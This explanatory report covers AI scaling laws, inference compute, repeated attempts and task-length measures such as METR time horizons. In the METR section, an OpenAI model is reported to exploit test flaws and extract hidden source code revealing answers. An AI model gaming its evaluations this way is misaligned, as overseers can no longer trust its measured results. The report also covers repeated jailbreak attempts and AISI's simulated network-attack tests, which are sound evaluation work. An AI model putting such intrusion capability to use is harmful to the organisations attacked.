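The score can also depend heavily on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose L × T averages 2 across a test. The model scores 14% if all the questions are equally hard, but 46% if L × T is 0.1 for half of them and 3.9 for the rest. Scores on a test with a wide mix of easy and hard questions will therefore start rising earlier and rise more gradually.

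Real tests depart from the formula in several other ways. Many answers can be worded in more than one way, so the chance of producing one exact text understates the chance of being right. An early mistake can make later steps wrong, though the model may notice and correct it. If a model always chooses its most probable token, raising the right token's probability from 45% to 55% can switch the answer from wrong to right. Guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice tests, so scores start above zero.

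The formula is a reasonable explanation of the shape but a poor way to predict a score. For example, Chinchilla's loss on a collection of ordinary web text was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Every benchmark has its own S-curve, and once most models are near the top or bottom of it, their scores barely show which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one number. Ho and colleagues (2025) developed the method using item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who have taken different exams.

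Each AI model has one ability, A, and each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a steepness, s. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best match all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough to link them. The formula is the one used for Elo ratings, except that a benchmark replaces the second player and the steepness can differ between benchmarks.

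According to Fogelson and colleagues, the resulting index correlates strongly with the logarithm of training compute and is roughly linear in it. This is a logarithmic return, and by the same algebra as for Elo, the odds of a correct answer on any one benchmark follow a power law in compute. But the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because models trained with more compute tend to be newer and so also benefit from better algorithms and data.

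Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the recent rise in the best score at about 15 index points a year, using data up to December 2025. A later Epoch page, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Ord estimated that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, was growing about 12-fold a year, or 3.6 doublings. Dividing the points gained per year by the doublings per year gives roughly 4 points per doubling of effective compute. This is a rough guide, since the two rates come from different periods and newer models also use more inference compute.

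A point on the index has no fixed practical value. Epoch could multiply every ability and difficulty by ten and divide every steepness by ten, and all the predicted scores would stay the same. The effect of a gain also depends on how difficult the benchmark is relative to the model's ability. With a steepness of 0.1, ten extra points raise a model's score from 38% to 62% on a benchmark whose difficulty is close to the model's ability, but only from 95% to 98% on one where its ability already exceeds the difficulty by 30 points.

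The same is true of paid work. A company whose tasks are just beyond today's models might gain a lot from the next ten points, while one whose tasks are already easy for them, or still far too hard, might gain nothing. The index also doesn't measure abilities that none of its benchmarks test.

### Diminishing returns and the replies to Ord

When Kaplan and colleagues described the scaling laws in 2020, they wrote that power laws imply diminishing returns. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note that predates Ord's essay, the writer Gwern proposed reserving the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict.

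That definition suits a forecaster, who wants to know whether a trend has broken. It is less useful to an investor, because a trend can hold and still become too expensive to follow. Ord was mainly concerned with the expense and never claimed that the scaling laws had failed.

Another reply is that computing keeps getting more efficient. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes the abstract computation in a scaling law from the energy and time needed to perform it. Better chips, number formats and software allow more computation for the same energy, so a developer can keep reducing loss, despite diminishing returns to compute, without using ever more energy.

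Lu gives a formula for reducible loss over time when the power budget is constant and efficiency keeps doubling. With Hoffmann's exponents and no efficiency gains, a developer who had already used one year's worth of compute would need another 90 years to halve the reducible loss, and roughly 8,000 more to halve it again. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, the first halving would take about 7 years and each later one about 9. Lu takes the 16-month figure from research on image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019, so it is only illustrative for language models.

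*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, left out the floor. Its example target was a loss of 0.68 nats per token, which is far below the floors estimated for Hoffmann's text, so no gain in efficiency could reach it on that text.

Ord had partly anticipated this reply. He accepted an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, but argued that this only lowers the constant in front of the law. Although a single reduction would make little difference, a constant that shrinks by the same factor every year can offset compute requirements that keep growing by the same factor. This is why Lu's halvings take equal times. Lu calls the repeated doublings a requirement for continued scaling, so the reply works only as long as engineers can deliver them.

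Better methods may raise the exponent as well as lower the constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that at large budgets, of roughly 10²³ operations, the compute saved by dividing the budget in Hoffmann's way instead of Kaplan's grows approximately as a power of compute. Fogelson and colleagues likewise report recent findings that much algorithmic progress raises the exponent, and so helps the largest models most.

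Ord clarified his view in February 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He was neutral on whether the official scaling laws would continue to hold. He claimed that adding more chips was becoming less effective at producing practically useful abilities, and that this could happen even if loss kept falling as those laws predicted. He expected the boost that scaling had given to AI progress since 2020 to become about half as important, but acknowledged that new ways of using compute might replace the old ones.

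He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and perhaps a little in 2026. Epoch's figure of 14 points a year shows no sharp slowdown up to September 2026, which is compatible with his forecast but does little to test it.

In the same thread, Ben West asked about OpenAI's claim that stronger models bring in the revenue to pay for more compute. On the company's charts, compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. West asked whether anyone had evidence of how a model's value changes with its abilities. For instance, a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth much more than twice as much.

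Ord offered no such evidence, but he doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue. If it had, revenue would follow a power law in compute with an exponent of almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 for loss. He thought it would be a strange coincidence for something as messy as a company's sales to produce an exponent so close to 1, and stranger still for the exponent to stay the same when developers changed how they used their compute. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He didn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

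He had nevertheless acknowledged in the Forethought essay that the financial returns could be large. If income rises much faster than the technical measures of quality, he wrote, each extra unit of compute could earn more than the last. That would explain why a few companies were each investing as much as they could.

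## Inference compute: exams, open problems and simulated network attacks

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), charted o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States, against training compute in one chart and inference compute in another. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line in both, but the compute axes were logarithmic and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

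ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Its *OpenAI o1 Results* reports that o1 took 70 hours on 400 of these puzzles, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o took 30 minutes.

Toby Ord estimates that each of OpenAI's charts spans a hundredfold rise in compute. Over that range, extra inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 9 percentage points per doubling. The odds of a right answer rose sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1, which means they grew as compute to the power of 0.6. If each question counts as an opponent, as it does in Epoch's index, that is a gain of 73 Elo per doubling. Stockfish 11 gains about as much when its thinking time doubles from four to eight seconds a move.

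### What the axis hides

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord objected to how people were reading these charts. A logarithmic vertical axis, as in the usual chart of Moore's law, makes explosive growth look steady. A logarithmic horizontal axis instead makes the trend look more impressive, because it compresses costs that would otherwise run off the side of the page.

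Exponentially growing costs are typical of brute force, so Ord compared o1 with actual brute force. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models on the same problems up to 10,000 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Their curves were also nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, so the o1 chart couldn't show whether o1 was doing anything cleverer than guessing repeatedly. Ord guessed that it was, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

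He would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. Alpha-beta search, for example, halves the exponent in the compute a game program needs, which doubles the slope. He also pointed to a chart in which human experts improved much faster with extra time on machine-learning research tasks than the language models did.

Ord is right about what the chart leaves out, but the missing numbers matter more than the axis's logarithmic scale. If an answer at the 20% end costs a cent, an answer at the 80% end costs a dollar. If the first costs $30, the second costs $3,000.

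### Paying once or paying at every use

The other o1 chart covered training by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the reasoning that worked. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, found that its slope was almost exactly half as steep as the first chart's. A hundredfold rise in RL compute took accuracy from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart shows roughly the same slope, with o1 and its successor o3 going from about 26% to 88% on a version of the same exam over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

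In the example Ord examined, the reasoning model's chains of thought were about 30 times longer, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. RL added about 1% to the one-off cost of training because it started from a small base. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on the original training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord thought leading developers were near that point in October 2025, and that more inference would be the main way left to turn compute into performance.

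He estimates that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the RL compute. The estimate depends heavily on how much inference compute it takes to match a given increase in training compute. He assumes that 100 times the training compute is worth 1,000 times the inference compute, then squares the 1,000 because RL's slope is half as steep. At the rate Jones found in Hex, 100 times the training compute is worth about 225 times the search, and squaring that gives roughly 50,000, which is a twentieth of his estimate but still unaffordable.

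Developers may still have reason to do RL. In the thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord suggested dividing compute between the original training, RL and inference in proportion to what each gains per doubling, perhaps 3:1:2.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference often helps more than extra RL on problems a model can already solve with enough thought. It takes the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt" because the figure comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers. In one comparison of RL methods, the better method had more than twice the slope of the other, though at far smaller budgets than OpenAI's. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of its training costs.

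### From $3,000 a puzzle to 52 cents

Epoch's larger disagreement was about how long the inference cost lasts. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good test of this because ARC Prize publishes costs next to scores.

In late 2024 o3 scored 76% at an estimated $20 a puzzle and 88% at about $3,000. Halving its failure rate, from 24% to 12%, therefore cost 150 times as much. Ord observed that an untrained person would solve a puzzle for $3. He assumed that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut costs about fourfold a year, which would bring $3,000 down to $3 in about five years. His best guess was that AI systems would pass 88% at that price in less than six years.

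In an April 2025 thread, Ord (2025) reported that ARC Prize had raised its cost estimate for the cheaper o3 setting from $20 to $200. He presumed that the estimate for the more expensive setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000.

By July 2026, though, ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. In under two years, the cost per puzzle had fallen by a factor of about 5,800 from the first estimate for o3, and the failure rate had fallen by a factor of six.

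The cost of a given level of performance has probably fallen faster on ARC-AGI than it has in general, because developers can train on puzzles of the same kind, and OpenAI had tuned o3 for them. Epoch AI estimates that this cost usually falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December, another reached that score with about 5 million tokens, for roughly a third of the price. Even if costs fell tenfold each year, $3,000 would have fallen only to about $80 by July 2026.

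Epoch itself has doubts about the rate, because small models that learn by imitating larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a fixed benchmark score had dropped remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had needed more expensive models. Buyers pay the price Ord describes if they need today's best score now, but little if they can wait a year or two.

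### How repeated attempts add up

The brute-force method is worth a closer look because its mathematics is simple enough to explain where a logarithmic return can come from. Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts, 63% with 100 and nearly 100% with 1,000. At first, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance of success. Later, every further hundred attempts shrinks the chance of failure by the same factor. The chance of success doesn't grow logarithmically in either phase.

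An exam with a mix of problems behaves differently. The last column of this table is for an invented exam with four equal groups of problems, where p is 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | One problem with p = 1% | Share solved on the mixed exam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 68% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 91% |

After the first row, each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 16 to 25 points, much like the line on OpenAI's chart. By 100 attempts, the model has solved nearly all of the easiest group, most of the second and almost none of the hardest. Each further tenfold increase makes another group solvable.

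More generally, after k attempts the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so how fast the unsolved share shrinks depends on how many very hard problems there are. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k the unsolved share falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the unsolved share implies that the density of very hard problems has this form.

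For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). A hundred attempts leave about 1% of the problems unsolved, and a thousand leave about 0.1%. If b is 0.3, which means many more problems have p near zero, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get past AI models' safety training. The failure rate on each item fell exponentially, but the average across items usually followed a power law. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Attackers got every request past it within the permitted attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

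Brown and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests, show the same effect. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. If all the faults had been equally hard, five attempts at each would have fixed 58%. Five attempts actually fixed just under 30%, and 250 attempts fixed 56%.

So a shallow slope on an exam may reflect the exam's mix of problems as much as the model. Fogelson and colleagues add that benchmark designers seldom choose that mix deliberately. For someone with a single problem to solve, what matters is p, the model's chance of solving that problem on each attempt. A hundred attempts may be well worth making if p is 1%, but no number of attempts will help if it is zero. The small Pythia models, for example, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in a competitive programming set and solved none.

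Making 250 attempts beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts at each fault by DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and fixed more faults than one attempt at each by GPT-4o, which cost $39, or by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $51.

### Finding the right answer in the pile

All these figures depend on having a way to recognise a correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, software tests checked the answers. Without such a check, most of the gain disappears.

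Brown and colleagues gave the small Llama 3 model mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. With 100 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one right answer on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts that rose to 98.44%. They then tried to pick one final answer per problem, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score the candidates. The best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same increase in attempts. Voting misses a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts because that answer will never be the most common one.

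Better models and better scoring narrow the gap. OpenAI reported that o1 got 74% on AIME with one attempt per question and 83% with a vote among 64. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring model raised the score to 93%. Cutting the errors from 26% to 7% still took a thousand times as much compute.

Even a fairly good checker isn't enough when right answers are rare, so checkers have to be more reliable as problems get harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, an accepted answer has about a 50% chance of being right. If the model is right 0.1% of the time, the chance drops to about 9%. More attempts don't help, because the checker accepts wrong answers at the same rate each time.

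Ordinary software tests fall short of this. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. In the programming contest set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

### Open problems at $300 each

Mathematicians have a much stricter checker in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A proof that passes Lean's check is almost certainly valid, however many failed attempts came before it. Epoch used Lean to measure what AI systems can do on unsolved problems.

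*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 68 conjectures from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of those problems, chose conjectures that he considered important and difficult, and whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. All 68 were open in August 2026.

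Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with up to $300 of compute and 72 hours of working time per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems.

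| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Spending eleven times as much raised the score from 3% to 7%, a gain that would look tiny on a chart of benchmark scores. Counting the failures, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each, so by that measure the returns diminished sharply.

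But the number of solved problems more than doubled, and $67,000 is roughly a year's pay for a junior mathematician. Ord objects that users must pay for inference every time they use it, but a conjecture only needs to be proved once, so the cost here is a one-off, like the cost of training. One solution can also lead to others. Quanta Magazine reports that after an earlier AI result, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems within days.

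The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* had raised this possibility in general terms. Its author thought logarithmic returns would probably keep expensive inference from being widely used, but that they might matter less if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The Erdős results are a modest example of this. Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped them all.

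Most of the extra money went on problems that Astra never solved. The cheapest successful attempts on the three newly solved problems cost only $1,385 in total, but nobody could have known in advance which problems to pick. The failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve the remaining problems, because Epoch tried most of them only two to five times each. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, three attempts would still all fail 30% of the time.

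Epoch AI warns that the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol, so they don't form a proper curve of success against cost. The budget also had to cover translating each proof into Lean, which can be harder than finding it, so the budget could have run out after a model found the right idea but before it finished the translation. An earlier OpenAI proof about an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

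By 29 October 2026, the number of problems solved by people and AI systems had grown to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The results show that some method could solve many of the problems Astra failed on, but they are not further points on its $300 curve.

### Thirty-two steps through a network

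An attempt to solve an open problem in Lean gets no credit for partial progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an experiment that records both partial progress and completion. It built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, ending in full control of the network. Each model works alone with a fixed token budget, and AISI counts how many steps it completes.

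In results from early 2026, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of a simulated network attack with a budget of 10 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, averaged 9.8 steps with the same budget. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. AISI described the gains as roughly linear in the logarithm of the budget and saw no plateau in that range.

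With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

With ten times the tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps on average, and the newer model completed about six more than that at the same budget. Although the two gains were about the same size, Opus 4.6 still never completed the attack, while the newer model completed it three times. An attacker who wants control of the whole network may gain little more from reaching step 16 than step 10, though a partial intrusion can still do some damage.

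The completion rate rises later than the average number of steps completed because finishing requires success at every step. If a model had a 95% chance of success at each step and stopped at its first failure, it would complete 15 steps on average and finish 19% of the time. Raising that chance to 99% would increase the average to 27 steps, less than double, and the completion rate to 73%, nearly four times as high. Real steps vary in difficulty, so one hard step can keep the completion rate at zero while the average rises.

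Repeated attempts may help an attacker less against a real company than in the simulation. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 66% of the time, and ten about 97%. A failed attempt in the simulation only uses up tokens, but in a real company the first failure might alert the security staff, who could then close the route before the second attempt.

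AISI's network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The completion rate is uncertain even within the simulation, since 3 successes in 10 attempts could plausibly reflect a true rate from 7% to 65%.

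## Small error reductions and the length of tasks

AISI's simulated attack had a fixed length of 32 steps, and better models finished it more often. We can also fix the success rate and calculate how long a task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that gains which look tiny on tests of short questions can be large for long tasks.

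### From one step to a whole task

Suppose a model makes an error on each step with probability e, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The model's chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

The approximation holds because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time. For example, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% adds only half a percentage point to accuracy but raises that length from 69 steps to 138.

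| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Accuracy in the last row is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher than in the row above, but the task is more than 6,000 steps longer. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy adds only three or four steps, though the gain in percentage points is far larger.

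If the length keeps doubling from a single step, the accuracy per step goes from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. On a chart of accuracy, progress would seem to be running out, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay people for their time, so the length of task an AI system can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions. For somebody who only asks short questions, though, the gain is still just half a percentage point.

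### Adding up numbers from a dictionary

Sinha and colleagues suspected that language models that failed long puzzles often had the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. Some researchers had taken these failures as evidence that the models can't reason. To test the other explanation, Sinha's team designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge.

The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words determine its next step, and the dictionary contains all the information it needs.

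The first experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received one word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having answered every turn correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

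Larger models could carry out longer tasks, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from each family.

They then put many words into a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could handle only a few. Models that reasoned first did far better. The table gives the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time, and the error rate this would imply if errors were independent.

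| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's implied accuracy per step is less than 0.2 percentage points above Gemini's, but it could handle a list 18 times as long. (Newer models have since replaced all four.)

Using the same inference compute for parallel attempts helped much less than chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues gave a Gemma3 model as many tokens for separate attempts as its chain of thought would have used, and a majority vote among the attempts was only slightly better than a single attempt.

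A short computer program could add these lists perfectly, so the task is useful only for measurement. Real work involves many possible actions, often more than one good plan, and usually a chance to undo mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the first experiment, accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on. The cause might have been the growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

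Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after one with many errors. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text the way it began, so a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more probable.

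Qwen3 models with a chain of thought did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped the other models, but telling them to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results.

Under self-conditioning, a model's chance of making an error depends on whether it has made errors before, so errors are not independent. The effect on the length of task it can complete depends on whether it can recover from errors. If a single error ruins the task, self-conditioning makes no difference, because there are no earlier errors to influence the model before the first one. In that case, only the loss of accuracy in longer conversations shortens the run.

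When a model's errors are clustered, it can complete more long tasks without error than its average accuracy suggests. If a model makes an average of one error per 100 steps and the errors are independent, about 37% of its 100-step runs will be flawless. If the errors come in bursts of ten, with the same average, about 90% of the runs will be flawless.

Self-conditioning is more harmful on tasks where mistakes can be repaired, because a model is least reliable when it needs to recover. Sinha and colleagues looked through records of failed attempts on three tests of AI agents and judged that about 20% of the failures on general research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. They warn that such judgements are subjective.

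### METR's time horizons

We can measure the length of a task on a list of numbers by counting steps, but software projects are harder to divide into steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

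*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures this. The test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and typically about four engineers attempt each one. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times. For 29% of the tasks it had too little usable data and used an expert's figure instead. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and the time it takes doesn't count. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

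*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since picked up. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1, the revised suite it introduced that January, compared with 109 days on the old suite.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the January revision, which shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it could only say that the model's horizon was "at least 16 hours", and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The longest of these tasks took people about 30 hours, so the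 strongest models failed few of them, and METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate where a model's success rate crosses 50%.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's main results, crediting The Information: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

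Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts GPT-5's 80% horizon on the old suite at 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. A company that can't easily check the results would care more about the 80% horizon.

Deciding what counts as success is also a problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

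Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also tested judgement by asking models to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on OpenAI's real internal work, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

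### How much of the trend compute can explain

The step formula offers a simple explanation for the growth in horizons. Fogelson and colleagues combine it with the scaling laws for loss. If the error per step falls as a power of compute, the length of task a model can complete rises as a power of compute. This predicts the form of the observed growth correctly, but not its rate.

With Hoffmann's published exponents, error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so halving the error, and thereby doubling the length of tasks a model can complete, takes about 90 times the training compute. The training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Even at fivefold growth, one doubling of task length would take almost three years. Measured task length has doubled every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024.

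Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect of compute more directly. They compared large and small models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same training methods. The time horizon rose in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.454, so doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times the compute.

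The table shows how long a doubling would take under each exponent. The last column adds an estimate of progress in algorithms, which is equivalent to another 3.5-fold increase in compute each year.

| Source of the exponent | Compute multiple for twice the length | Months per doubling, compute growing fivefold a year | Months, with better algorithms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's published fit | 90 | 34 | 19 |
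| Corrected fit | 49 | 29 | 16 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 4.6 | 11 | 6 |

The last figure is close to the seven-month trend but is not independent evidence for it, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5 from that trend. Their 95% range for the 3.5 is about 2 to 37. They also used only two model families, inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The largest models fell slightly below the straight line, which may mean the exponent shrinks as compute grows.

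If their power law holds and algorithmic progress also depends on compute, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. That forecast started from the older, slower trend.

One reason 0.454 is so much larger than 0.15 is that the 0.15 describes errors in predicting tokens, and only a few tokens determine whether a task succeeds. Training methods hardly change within a family, so they explain little of the difference.

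The ability to repair mistakes may also matter. Suppose a step fails only if the model makes an error and then misses it when checking. If both probabilities fall as compute to the power −0.15 and are independent, the failure rate falls as compute to the power −0.30. A second independent check that improved at the same rate would bring the exponent to −0.45. Modest improvements in several abilities can therefore combine into a fast improvement overall. However, nobody has shown that this is the explanation, and real checks are rarely independent, since a model tends to overlook the same things twice.

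Neither exponent explains the faster pace since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows tenfold each year. That growth would require about 160 times the effective compute every year with the exponent from Whitfill and colleagues, and about three million times with Hoffmann's.

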